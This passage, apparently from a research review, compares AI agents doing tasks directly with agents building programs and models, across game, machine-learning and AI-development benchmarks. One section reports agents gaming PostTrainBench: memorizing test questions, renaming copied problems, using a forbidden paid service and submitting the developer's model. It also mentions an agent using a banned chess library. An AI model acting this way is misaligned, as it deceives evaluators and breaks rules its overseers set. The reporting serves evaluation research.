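| Sokoban | 0.700 | 0.850 | 0.867 |
| Each of the other eight games | 0.688 to 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The programs scored higher than GPT-5.2-High in three games, lower in five and the same in eight. Their average is higher only because of Peg Jump. Without that game, GPT-5.2-High would lead by 0.872 to 0.861. Lou and colleagues ran GPT-5.2-High only five times per game, so small differences like the one in Sokoban mean little. The difference in Bandit, where the player must learn by trial which option pays best, is too large to dismiss for that reason.

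The difference in running cost is much clearer. GPT-5.2-High and a version of GPT-5.2 that didn't reason at length played 240 games between them for about $640, or $2.67 per game. The programs cost almost nothing to run. These figures exclude the cost of writing the programs, so we can't tell from them how many games it would take to recoup that cost.

For two-player games, Lou and colleagues tested only the program that rejects illegal moves. They didn't try code-only players, which would usually have to search through the opponent's possible replies. With the program's help, Flash beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 16 games. Failing to follow the rules was evidently part of the problem with Flash's own play. In an earlier chess competition, 78% of its losses came from illegal moves.

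### Writing the rules and letting a search algorithm play

A language model can make such a search possible by writing the game's rules as a program, known as a code world model. The program lists the legal moves, works out the position that follows each one, and determines when the game is over and who has won. A standard search algorithm then uses the program to play hundreds of simulated games before each move. It tries promising moves in more of these games, then picks the move it has tried most often. The language model needs the rules but no knowledge of strategy.

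*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) compared a code world model paired with a search algorithm against the language model that wrote the world model, which chose its own moves. With GPT-5.4-mini at Connect Four, the code world model and search algorithm won 29 games and lost one. The language model made no illegal moves, so it lost because it chose poor legal ones. The experiment cost about 14 cents.

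The language model was only partly responsible for this success, because the search algorithm was supplied ready-made. Connect Four is also so well known that the model was probably recalling the rules when it wrote the simulator, which was correct on the first attempt.

Developers usually accept a simulator of this kind if it predicts every position correctly in a sample of random games. Aguilar Martín showed how a faulty simulator can pass, using a small chess-like game with an extra rule. If neither side has won after 100 turns, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players, who tend to last longer. If a rule decides a share r of random games, the chance that it never appears in a sample of N games is:

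chance of missing the rule = (1 − r)^N

For r = 0.025 and N = 40, the chance is about 36%. When Aguilar Martín gave GPT-5.4-mini the rules without the extra rule, 9 of the 20 simulators it wrote passed the check perfectly. Search using those nine simulators scored 34.5% against the same search algorithm using the true rules, where an even match would give about 50%. A search that treats every long game as a draw gains nothing from keeping its pieces. When the model received the complete rules, all 20 simulators passed, and search using them scored 47.1%.

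A larger sample of 200 random games would miss this rule less than 1% of the time, but it would almost certainly miss a rule that comes up once in 10,000 games. Showing the model more examples didn't help, because it translated the rules it was given and didn't infer the missing one. A better remedy is to test the simulator on positions that good players reach. In another game that Aguilar Martín designed, replacing one of 2,000 random test games with a game by a competent player exposed the fault.

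### Chess engines and the Tower of Hanoi

Some of the most striking contrasts between doing and building come from comparing separate tests, so they deserve more caution. In *LLM Chess*, OpenAI's o3, set to a low level of reasoning, had an Elo rating of about 758, the highest of the models that played against a chess engine. (Elo measures playing strength, and a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points out of eleven.) Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, studied 34 chess engines that Claude Code and Codex had written. The strongest, in Java, had a rating of about 2,094. Taken at face value, these ratings imply that o3 would score about one point against that engine in 2,200 games.

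These ratings aren't on the same scale. The rating for o3 is based on games against opponents rated by their results on a popular chess website, while the engines' ratings come from games against other engines. Researchers tested o3 in 2025, and newer models wrote the engines in 2026, so some of the difference may be due to a year of progress. Acher also helped the agents by installing missing software and reporting errors, but suggested no chess algorithms. The contrast fits the idea that models write programs that play chess better than the models themselves do, but it doesn't show how large the difference is for any one model.

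The engines also fall well short of the superhuman chess that Goldfeder and colleagues say is easy to program. This doesn't refute their claim, because Acher and Jézéquel weren't aiming for superhuman play and ended each session when progress stalled.

Their results are more informative about whether an agent can judge what it has built. The agents tested their engines in matches, but with too few games and too little thinking time, and they overestimated the ratings by roughly 200 to 1,100 points. One agent put its engine at 1,997 when the independent rating was 1,415, and work stopped after four prompts because the engine seemed to have met its target. Acher and Jézéquel then restarted the project with properly rated opponents, and the same model raised the engine to about 1,798 for about $30. A low score for building may therefore reflect poor testing rather than an inability to write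 a better program. There was also some cheating. One agent was supposed to write its engine in CSS, a language for styling web pages, but its early drafts used an existing Python chess library.

A similar dispute arose in 2025 over the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple asked reasoning models to list every move. The models solved small towers but failed completely by about 10 disks, which the researchers took as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning. Alex Lawsen replied that the longest lists exceeded what the models could output. In Lawsen's preliminary tests, several models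 had no difficulty writing a program that prints the moves for 15 disks.

Unlike a correct program, a model listing the moves itself is also more likely to make a mistake as the list gets longer. If it had a 99.9% chance of getting each move right, independently of the others, it would list all 1,023 moves correctly only about 36% of the time, and would almost never list all 32,767 correctly.

Failing to list the moves therefore shows that a model can't reliably carry out a long procedure by itself, not that it can't provide the solution. The Apple researchers found that giving the models the procedure didn't prevent the failure. By Chollet's measure, writing the program is weak evidence of intelligence, because the solution is a standard exercise in programming textbooks. The contrast between playing and writing a program also depends on the size of the puzzle. In the standard version that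 Lou and colleagues used, Gemini 2.5 Flash got full marks both ways.

### Why games are the easy case

Games give program writers the quick, low-stakes feedback they need. Flash's programs went through an average of 89 revisions, with an exact report of each illegal move. A company that wanted a program to negotiate its leases couldn't risk losing a lease with every revision.

Games also come with complete rules, and many are familiar. The programs' biggest leads over RTC-2B were in Wordle, 2048, Minesweeper and Breakout, which are famous games with plenty of published advice on how to win. These games may also suit programs for other reasons, such as a simple display, and the results can't separate those reasons from what the model already knew. With Aguilar Martín's missing rule, the model wrote a simulator that looked perfect and then lost, which gives some idea of what happens when instructions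 are incomplete, as they often are in ordinary work.

Even under these favorable conditions, Qwen3.8-27B made more progress by playing than by writing programs on 8 of the 31 tasks, although some of those differences may be due to chance. If a model can sometimes do better by playing a game itself, evaluators have little reason to assume that a score for building tools would reflect all of its skill at doing tasks directly when goals are vaguer and feedback is slower.

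## Machine-learning benchmarks with a fixed dataset and score

The game-playing programs worked because their author could write down rules for choosing a move. For many tasks nobody knows the rules, so engineers train a model on examples instead. In most benchmarks of whether AI agents can do this, the designers supply the data and a scoring method, the agent has a few hours to train a model, and the designers test the model on held-out data.

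*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which an agent trains a model to predict which of seven types of tree cover grows on a patch of land. The dataset describes about 581,000 patches with 54 numbers each. The agent gets about 465,000 of them for training, a simple training script to improve, and 40 minutes on one graphics chip. A second script, which the agent may not change, tests the finished model on about 58,000 other patches. The model from the supplied script gets 80.6% right. Models that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 trained averaged 97.2%, slightly above the 96.9% that human researchers had published under different conditions.

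This tests building separately from doing the task, since the trained model makes all the predictions. But people had done much of the work before the agent started. They had collected and labeled half a million patches, decided that tree cover was worth predicting, and chosen the percentage of correct answers as the measure of success. An agent told only to help manage a forest would have to do all of this first.

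### MLE-bench and RE-Bench

In 2024, OpenAI researchers published MLE-bench, a collection of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a supplied dataset. Kaggle awards medals to the top entrants, so the researchers could compare agents with people. An agent works on a competition for up to 24 hours, and the testers check whether its entry would have won a medal. In the first results, the best agent, OpenAI's o1-preview in a harness called AIDE, reached at least bronze level in 16.9% of the competitions. Rank and colleagues cite a 2025 result of up to 47% with a more advanced harness. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the best current agents probably do better.

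A Kaggle medal is a demanding standard, but the comparison with humans is uneven. Kaggle teams often spend weeks on an entry, and many publish their methods afterwards, so a model's training data may include descriptions of winning solutions. This possible exposure makes a medal weaker evidence of general intelligence in Chollet's sense, but it matters much less for judging whether the model is dangerous.

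RE-Bench, which the evaluation group METR also published in 2024, tested people and agents under the same conditions. It has seven environments based on AI research engineering tasks, such as rewriting code to run faster on a graphics chip. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. When both had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents.

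Agents did far better than experts under the two-hour limit, but experts did better under the 32-hour limit, so testing with only one limit would have been misleading. The agents ran on models from 2024, so the experts may since have lost their lead at 32 hours. Researchers later combined RE-Bench with other software tasks to estimate the length of job an agent can complete, measured by how long the job takes a human.

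### PostTrainBench

In PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues left more of the work to the agent. The agent receives a base model with about two to four billion weights and one test to prepare it for, but no training data or starter code. It can search the web, choose or write its own training examples, and use any training method. With four base models and seven tests, a full evaluation consists of 28 builds and costs up to $840 in chip time alone.

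Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had the highest average of any agent. The table gives its results on each test, averaged over the four small models. The third column shows how the untrained models did when Rank and colleagues changed the prompt format and included a few worked examples.

| Test | Untrained | Untrained, with examples in the prompt | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
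| Function calling | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Grade-school math | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Python functions | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Competition math | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

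In the weighted average, a test counts for more if the official training improved it less. Each test's weight is proportional to

1 ÷ (official score − untrained score)

With these weights, the average converts directly into the share of the official improvement that the agent matched:

(23.2 − 7.5) ÷ (51.1 − 7.5) = 36%

That share is an average over the seven tests. Opus 4.6 matched 89% of the official improvement in function calling but only 9% in creative writing.

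The result looks less impressive when compared with untrained models given examples in the prompt. Without function calling, the weighted average would be 18.9% for the models Opus 4.6 trained and 19.4% for these untrained models. Rank and colleagues explain that untrained models often get the answer right but give it in the wrong format, which simple training can correct. On the science test, training raised the small models' score from 8.5% to 25.5%, about the 25% expected from random guessing.

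Results were different for function calling, where a model reads a request and a description of a piece of software, then has to write the command that carries out the request, with every value exactly right. Training raised scores, while prompting with examples barely helped. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to a score of 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own finished version. An agent also trained another small model, SmolLM3-3B, to 91%, compared with an official score of 84%.

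Google's version was a general-purpose assistant, though, while the agent could sacrifice every other ability to improve function calling. Rank and colleagues scored each model only on the test it was trained for, so their results don't show how much it lost elsewhere. Running every finished model on all seven tests would show this. Google's 67% was also fairly easy to beat, since it was well below the 85% average for the four official versions. The 89% was far from typical for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, whose models averaged 30.8% on function calling and varied widely between runs.

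The 89% still matters for judging danger, because a harmful tool may need to do only one thing well. But it is weak evidence about whether an agent could turn a base model into a good all-round assistant.

The agents also made little use of their freedom. All of them relied on fine-tuning with chosen examples, and only Anthropic's models used reinforcement learning, as a second stage. Many agents stopped long before the ten-hour limit, some after two or three hours. When Rank and colleagues raised the limit to 20 hours, agents still often quit before the tenth.

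Scores still rose quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9%, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% within about six months. Much stronger models have appeared since, so 23.2% reflects the agents of early 2026, not a current limit.

### How agents broke the rules of PostTrainBench

PostTrainBench agents can read the test questions and measure their models on them as they work. The only safeguard against training on the questions is a rule, which many agents broke. In one audit, an AI model checking for violations raised 23 flags against five agents, 12 of them against Opus 4.6 in 84 runs. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 science questions and repeated them ten times so that the small model it was training would memorize them. Opus 4.6 copied Python problems into its training data and, in one case, changed only the function names, by adding "_custom" to them.

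Other violations came after hours of failed attempts. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's paid service to generate training data. At about hour seven, after several bad training runs, it used the service anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the limited amount of text the model could process at once. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted the developer's finished model. It wrote in a code comment that its own attempts had produced garbage.

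GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly violated the rules by training on questions from the function-calling test. This may have been partly a mistake, because the public copy of the test stores its questions under the label "train." The 89% result came from the same agent and test. Flagged runs received the untrained model's score, so that run presumably passed the check, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their checker can miss violations.

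They also suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, since Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags. The evidence for this is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags.

The penalties make the scores harder to use for assessing danger. If each flag against Opus 4.6 reset a different run, about one run in seven was scored as though the agent had done no training, so its average depends on following the rules as well as on skill. The rules also penalize both training on the test questions, which raises the score without producing a useful system, and downloading a better model, which produces what a malicious user would want. A test for danger should permit the download and keep the test questions out of the agent's reach.

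### Training models from scratch

Kampa and colleagues ruled out downloads by cutting off internet access. In six of their seven tasks, agents also had to train a model without pretrained weights. Besides predicting tree cover, the tasks include classifying small photographs, sorting news stories, and predicting which molecules inhibit HIV. Agents had between 40 minutes and two hours for each task. Seven agents each tried every task five times, for a total of 245 runs.

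The design borrows from autoresearch, a project the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. An autoresearch agent edits the code that trains a small chat model on one graphics chip, measures the result, and edits the code again. Others have since adapted the project to genomics, finance and robotics. This kind of loop works when one number can show whether an edit helped, and a person has to choose that number before the agent starts.

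The overall score in 1GC-7RC is the average percentage improvement over the supplied training script. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 30.2%, and four of the seven agents scored between 28% and 31%. Qwen 3.6 Plus came last with 18.8%. These averages depend heavily on how good each supplied script was. Nearly half of Opus 4.7's total comes from classifying photographs, where it doubled accuracy from 34% to 69%. The supplied script for that task goes through the data only five times, so longer training may account for part of the gain. In a task about forecasting electrical transformer temperatures, the supplied method was already close to the best published result, and Opus 4.7 improved on it by only 2%.

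Six of the tasks have a published human result. The best agent's average was better on four, slightly worse on forecasting, and clearly worse on predicting HIV inhibition (0.778 against 0.848, where 1 is perfect). Kampa and colleagues caution that the published results come from different setups. They also kept a separate final test for only three of the seven tasks. In the other four, agents could test their models during the run on the same data used for their final scores, which may have inflated the results.

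Running more experiments didn't help by itself. Qwen 3.6 Plus launched the most training scripts, including 36 in one attempt at the molecule task, but all 36 used the same basic design with different settings. Opus 4.7 launched the fewest and tried three to seven designs per task. GPT-5.5 often trained several small models and combined their predictions, and it did well using about half of its allotted time.

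Outright failures were rare. In the most common kind, the agent trained a working model but saved it in a form that the scoring script couldn't load. A user could probably fix that in minutes, so counting such a run as a failure understates the agent's skill at machine learning. The error does show that the agent hadn't tested the model the way the user would run it.

### Robot controllers, policies and hardware

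The benchmarks described so far mostly require one kind of product, a trained model. *RLE-BENCH* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 51 simulated robotics tasks with much more varied products. In some, the agent trains a policy, a network that chooses a robot's movements. One policy has to make a humanoid robot copy 20 seconds of dancing by sending commands 50 times a second to 29 joints. In another task, the agent writes a program that empties a bin of metal brackets. In a third, it designs a wheeled base that has to work with three robot arms.

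A group of kitchen tasks comes closest to the everyday meaning of making a tool for someone else. A builder agent has eight hours to write software for controlling a robot arm, along with a manual. Five fresh agents then use the software and manual for a kitchen task that the builder never saw, and their performance determines the builder's score.

Ma and colleagues tested 11 combinations of model and harness. The table shows five of them on six of the nine task groups. Scores run from 0 to 100, but each group has its own scoring formula, so they aren't percentages of tasks completed.

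| What the agent built | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen tools for other agents | 86.2 | 74.6 | 55.9 | 41.4 | 19.4 |
| Policies for a humanoid robot | 78.9 | 77.6 | 76.8 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Policies for robot arms | 63.9 | 65.4 | 63.0 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Systems that locate a moving block | 71.3 | 60.7 | 40.3 | 12.6 | 15.4 |
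| A program that empties a bin | 92.6 | 68.6 | 36.9 | 68.2 | 46.0 |
| A wheeled base for three arms | 61.3 | 56.3 | 52.4 | 54.6 | 38.9 |
| Overall, all nine groups | 73.4 | 64.0 | 53.4 | 48.7 | 38.9 |

Building tools evidently takes several separate abilities. Opus 5 was nearly as good as Astra at training a humanoid robot but far worse at writing a program to empty a bin. The gap between the best and cheapest agents also depends on what they build. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cost about $39 for all 51 tasks and Astra about $3,900, yet DeepSeek came within about 11 points of Astra in both groups of policies. In the kitchen, Astra led by 67 points. An evaluator who tested only policy training would greatly underestimate the gap between them. Since each score comes from a single run, small differences between agents mean little.

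The robot-arm policies' performance depended heavily on the feedback agents got. Agents could test their policies in the simulator during development. When the final test resembled those trials, the final score was within five points of the last development score. In other tasks, the final test included disturbances the agents had never seen, and scores fell by 19 points in one simulator and 41 in another. Several agents invented disturbances to train against, but none eliminated the drop. Aguilar Martín's game simulators had a similar weakness, because they passed every check their developer had thought to run but were still faulty.

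Most agents designed a structurally sound wheeled base, but none earned any credit for the base's margin of stability when standing still. Ma and colleagues scored each base with the arm it handled worst, and every base had too little margin with at least one arm. The instructions mentioned stability but not how the testers would measure it.

### What the designers decide, and what the builder could do alone

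All five benchmarks give the agent a goal that someone has already turned into a score. They differ in how much else the designers provide.

| Benchmark | What the designers fix | What the agent decides | What the score is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | The prediction problem, data and measure | How to prepare the data and which model to build | Past medal winners |
| RE-Bench | Seven research-engineering problems and their measures | How to solve each one | Experts with the same time limits |
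| PostTrainBench | The small model, the test and the prompt format | Training data and method | The developers' finished models |
| 1GC-7RC | Data, a starting script and the measure | Model design and training method | The starting script and published results |
| RLE-Bench | The simulator, the form of the product and the measure | Programs, training methods or physical design | Fixed scoring formulas |

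Even in PostTrainBench, where the agent has to find its own data, it doesn't have to notice that a specialized system would be useful or decide whether to train one. A block-locating task in RLE-Bench left the choice of method open and supplied a graphics chip. Only GPT-6 Astra used the chip, training a small network as a backup for when its depth readings were unreliable. The other agents may have decided they didn't need a network, a choice that can't be observed in a benchmark that requires one.

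None of the five benchmarks reports how well the builder would do the same task itself. RLE-Bench comes closest, because the agent operates a robot directly in some tasks, but it delivers a finished product in different ones. A direct score would be informative for the tree-cover data, because an agent labeling each patch from 54 numbers would probably do much worse than the 97% its trained model achieves. It would be pointless for the dancing robot, since no large language model can send commands to 29 joints 50 times a second.

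In PostTrainBench, by contrast, the builder is almost certainly better at the tasks than the models it trains. The small models that Opus 4.6 trained got 41% on grade-school math, which Opus 4.6 could do far better itself. Part of the reason is that a model with a few billion weights can learn only so much, and even the official versions got just 29% on competition math. A poor result may therefore reflect the limits of the small model the builder was given.

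The two abilities can also depend on each other. When Claude Opus 4.5 trained a small model to give health advice, it wrote some of the example questions and answers itself, so those examples could only be as good as its own advice. Giving the agents the seven tests themselves would take little time compared with ten hours of training, and would show whether they build better models for the subjects they know best.

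## Benchmarks in which agents build complete AI systems

Post-training a small model is only one stage in making an AI system. Someone also has to pre-train the base model, write the software that runs it, and work out what the finished system should do. Newer benchmarks test agents on more of this work. Singularity-Bench, which Zhou and colleagues released in November 2026, covers six stages of building and running an AI agent.

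### The six tasks in Singularity-Bench

In each task, the agent gets a goal, basic starting code, a time limit and one to 16 high-end Nvidia chips (GB300s), but no internet access. Zhou and colleagues compare the agent's system with one that human engineers built, running on the same hardware.

In the pre-training task, one of three that involve training, the agent designs a language model and trains it from scratch on eight million web documents. The score is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text that wasn't in its training data. A perplexity of 14 means that the model predicts the next token about as well as a random guess among 14 equally likely tokens.

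Mid-training is extra training on selected data, between pre-training and post-training. In the mid-training task, the agent gets a small base model and about 700 billion tokens of web text, math, code and worked reasoning. This is far more than it can use in 12 hours, so it has to choose what to train on. Every resulting model then gets the same five hours of reinforcement learning before it is tested on math, programming and science. In the post-training task, the agent runs the reinforcement learning itself to turn an existing model into a better coding agent.

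The other three tasks do not involve changing the model's weights. In the inference task, the agent writes software to run a large model for 16 coding sessions at once, and the score is the money this service would earn per chip-hour at fixed prices. In the harness task, the agent writes a coding harness, which three models use for five programming jobs. In the cluster task, the agent divides 16 chips among 28 models. The score is the share of requests answered on time, multiplied by the share of requests that get a complete answer, averaged across the models.

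| Task | What the agent starts with | Time and chips | Human-built reference | Reference score | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Basic training code and web text | 12 hours, 4 chips | The published recipe for OLMo 2, an open language model | 14.17 (lower is better) | 12.77 |
| Mid-training | A base model, training software and 15 datasets | 12 hours, 4 chips | PRISM, a published mixture of training data | 17.5% | 31.9% |
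| Post-training | A model, a minimal training framework and 655 practice tasks | 12 hours, 4 chips | Miles, a reinforcement-learning framework | 53.9% | 53.3% |
| Inference | General AI software and a slow example server | 12 hours, 4 chips | SGLang, software for running language models | $8.18 | $11.52 |
| Harness | Python's standard library and models for testing | 6 hours, 1 chip | Claude Code | 0.438 | 0.468 |
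| Cluster | A simple policy for assigning chips | 4 hours, 16 chips | Nvidia's Dynamo, with a scheduler | 0.460 | 0.510 |

To combine the tasks, Zhou and colleagues divide each of the agent's scores by the reference score and average the six ratios. They turn the pre-training ratio upside down because low perplexity is good. For Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, this gives:

index = (1.11 + 1.82 + 0.99 + 1.41 + 1.07 + 1.11) ÷ 6 = 1.25

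A score of 1 means that an agent equals the human references on average. Opus 5.5 beat five of the references and practically tied with the sixth. The other ten agents averaged 0.60, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex, scored 0.97.

The index is an average, and scores vary a lot between tasks. Mid-training alone accounts for more than half of Opus 5.5's margin over 1, and without that task its index would be 1.14. A failed task counts as zero, and six of the 11 agents got zero for inference. One of them, Kimi K3 in Codex, had written a server that would have earned $2.70 per chip-hour, but the model running on it answered only 74% of a set of math problems correctly, and the task required about 88%.

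Zhou and colleagues also had agents try to cheat on the benchmark, found that many attacks worked in a standard testing framework, and added safeguards that caught every attack they tried.

### How strong the human references were

Zhou and colleagues conclude that Opus 5.5 "may have the skills needed to reach the singularity," by which they mean the point where agents can take full charge of AI development. This conclusion depends partly on how hard the references were to beat. For Singularity-Bench, they took recipes and software that people had developed for other conditions and ran them within the benchmark's limits. Nobody developed a reference under those limits, whereas the human experts in RE-Bench worked under the same time limits as the agents.

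The OLMo 2 recipe, for example, comes from a much longer training run. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, and engineers usually lower it toward the end so that the weights settle. The shortened recipe lowered the rate to a tenth of its peak over nearly the whole run, then to zero in the last 1.3%. Opus 5.5 lowered it to zero over the last 40%. It also chose a smaller model after measuring how fast the chips ran, and got a better result with half the computation.

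That is good engineering, but a human engineer with 12 hours to adapt the recipe might well have made the same changes. Zhou and colleagues tried two OLMo configurations and kept the better one, much less tuning than Opus 5.5 did. Three other agents also beat this reference.

In mid-training, the reference, PRISM, was at a disadvantage for a different reason, the format of its training data. The five hours of reinforcement learning mostly taught models to answer in the required format, so models that already used it had an advantage. Opus 5.5 put every training example into that format, while PRISM spends more than half of its training on raw web text and code.

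Format explains only part of Opus 5.5's lead. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also trained their models on well-formatted answers, but they removed the reasoning that led to those answers, and their models scored only 9% to 11% on competition math. Opus 5.5 kept the reasoning and taught its model to finish within the length limit, and that model scored 29%.

SGLang was probably the strongest baseline, because it is mature software and Zhou and colleagues used the settings recommended for the model. The server that Opus 5.5 wrote completed 983 requests to SGLang's 705, even though both typically produced text at about the same speed. They differed mainly in waiting time. 90% of requests to Opus 5.5's server began to get an answer within half a second, compared with 12 seconds for SGLang. SGLang started requests in the order they arrived, while Opus 5.5's server gave priority to those that needed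 less preparation.

But SGLang has to work for many models and many kinds of traffic, while Opus 5.5's server only had to run one model for one kind of user. The result is a good example of a specialized system beating a general one. It doesn't mean Opus 5.5 could replace the people who maintain SGLang.

Opus 5.5's win was also less reliable than the table suggests. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the inference task at four lower reasoning settings, Opus 5.5 beat SGLang at two and lost at the other two. GPT-6.1 Sol beat SGLang only at the highest setting. In the harness task, Opus 5.5's lead came from one extra bug fix. Each fix adds 1/15 to the score, so without that fix Opus 5.5 would have scored 0.401 and lost to Claude Code. In post-training, Opus 5.5's model and the Miles model each solved 18 tasks that the other missed. "Matched or beat all six" fairly describes one set of runs, but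 a second set could easily come out differently.

Agents scored far lower on Mini-Frontier-Lab, a benchmark from Meta and four universities, than on Singularity-Bench. Faisal (2026), in *Meta Hands AI Agents the Keys to an AI Lab*, reported that the benchmark's 29 tasks range from pre-training a model to running a finished assistant. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, reached the human-expert standard in only 3.4% of its attempts. In Singularity-Bench, agents beat the human reference in 12 of 66 attempts, or 18%. The tasks differ, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason to ask which baseline is meant by "better than the human baseline."

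### Research or the reuse of recipes

Opus 5.5 built its winning systems almost entirely from publicly known techniques. It trained with Muon, a published alternative to the standard training algorithm. Its server used speculative decoding, in which the software guesses the next tokens with little computation and the model then checks them, and prefix caching, which reuses computation from earlier parts of a conversation. All ten agents that produced a pre-trained model chose the same broad design, and none tried the main alternative, in which only part of the model processes each token.

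The skill required was choosing among known methods and getting them to work together before time ran out. Opus 5.5 had started its main pre-training run after 44 minutes and based the learning rate on clock time so that training would finish properly before the deadline. Weaker agents often failed to manage their runs this well. Four of the mid-training runs used only 1.7 to 4.2 of their 12 hours because the agent misread the time, declared the work finished too soon or ended its session while the model was still training. MiniMax M3 lost its entire pre-training run in Codex because one malformed command ended the session before it had saved anything.

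PreTrainBench, another test of pre-training, makes it even harder to separate research from the reuse of recipes. The agent gets 16 graphics chips, 24 hours and internet access, so it could score highly by finding a good recipe online and following it, without discovering anything. One can also argue that the benchmark does measure research, because human researchers read papers and copy code too, and getting a recipe to work on new hardware takes skill.

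Cutting off internet access wouldn't show whether an agent devised a method or recalled it. Opus 5.5 had no internet access in Singularity-Bench and still knew about the Muon optimizer, presumably from its training data. *InferenceBench*, which gives agents two hours to speed up a language model on one chip, raises the same concern about narrow benchmarks, where good results may come from "memorized recipes rather than genuine optimization."

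A better approach is to compare agents with a human baseline that already uses the best known recipes. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model more efficiently, so its human record reflects repeated attempts at that goal. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the AI company Prime Intellect ran 18 models on the part of the contest that concerns training algorithms. Each of the 153 runs used eight chips, and some lasted eight days. According to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the best run, by Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record, and the best run by Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6%.

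Opus 5 had comfortably beaten the OLMo 2 recipe in Singularity-Bench, with a perplexity of 12.89. The two contests have different rules, but the contrast suggests that a record people have tuned for the contest is much harder to beat than a recipe borrowed from elsewhere. Beating such a record would be better evidence of research ability, because the agent would have found something the human competitors had missed. Even then, it might have succeeded through patient adjustment rather than the kind of new idea that open-ended trials such as InnovationEval are meant to detect.

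Reusing known recipes is still useful to a company that wants to automate its engineering, provided the agent applies them reliably. The distinction between reuse and discovery matters mainly for forecasts that agents will speed up AI progress by making their own discoveries.

### Working out what to build

In all these benchmarks, the instructions state what counts as a good product. *τ^τ-Bench* (pronounced "hyper-tau-bench"; Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find that out for themselves. They have to build a customer-service agent for a business, such as an airline or a bank, whose rules aren't written down in any one place.

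The builder gets business records such as handbooks, support transcripts, spreadsheets of fees, email threads, screenshots and recorded calls. Shi and colleagues made these by splitting a known set of rules into single facts, such as the amount of a fee, and scattering the facts across the records. The benchmark has 2,868 records, and the text alone exceeds 5.5 million tokens. In some tasks, the builder can learn a few of the facts only by asking the client, who is played by a language model. The designers know where they put every fact, so they can check which ones a builder never asked about.

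The builder may also inherit a flawed earlier version of the agent, and the business's own software may have faults. For example, the software may save a change but report that the request timed out, so an agent that tries again could make the same change twice. The builder has to choose from an approved list of models and keep within a budget for the average conversation.

Once the builder has finished, its agent deals with simulated customers who want to cancel a flight, say, or dispute a fee. It passes if it leaves the business's database in the correct state and tells the customer what they need to know. The score is:

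score = pass rate − (average cost ÷ budget − 1)

The second part applies only when the agent goes over budget, and the score can't fall below zero. An agent that passed half of its conversations but went 20% over budget would score 50% − 20% = 30%.

Across 53 tasks, the best builder, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, produced agents that passed 23.9% of their conversations, while expert-written agents passed 82.2%. Shi and colleagues treat the expert figure as a ceiling, so it doesn't measure how well an ordinary developer would do with the same records and client.

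Builders searched for keywords in records they needed to read, and hardly spoke to the client, even when one question would have revealed a missing rule. They also tended to patch the first design that ran instead of trying others, and spent too much of the budget in some cases and too little in others.

Working out the requirements (recovering the specification) is a separate skill from writing the software, because mistakes in the two show up differently. A bug may crash the program or produce an error message, but a program that applies the wrong refund rule runs normally. The builder can't see the real test, so it writes its own practice conversations, which contain the same wrong rule and so don't reveal the mistake. Aguilar Martín's faulty game simulators passed their checks in much the same way. A builder that programs well but doesn't think to question the client will therefore produce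 a system that looks finished to it.

Shi and colleagues point out that with no limit on cost, a developer could get a good agent by giving a leading model the rules and tools. So a strong model can probably serve these customers itself if someone tells it the rules. In the games, models got better results by building than by acting directly. Here, a test of direct performance with the rules supplied would overstate how useful the model is to a business that asks it to build an agent from messy records.

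The 23.9% doesn't separate the difficulty caused by the missing rules from the difficulty caused by faulty software and tight budgets. Because the designers can switch each obstacle on or off, evaluators could test the effect of the missing rules by giving the same builder a complete list and changing nothing else. The rise in the score would measure the effect of the rules it had failed to discover. In the airline and retail tasks, Shi and colleagues changed every fee and limit from the public versions, so a builder can't succeed by remembering the old ones.

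### Successors and specialists

Building a successor is different from building a specialist. A successor is a general system that could take over most of its builder's work, including building the next system. A specialist only has to do one job and can be far less capable than its builder at everything else.

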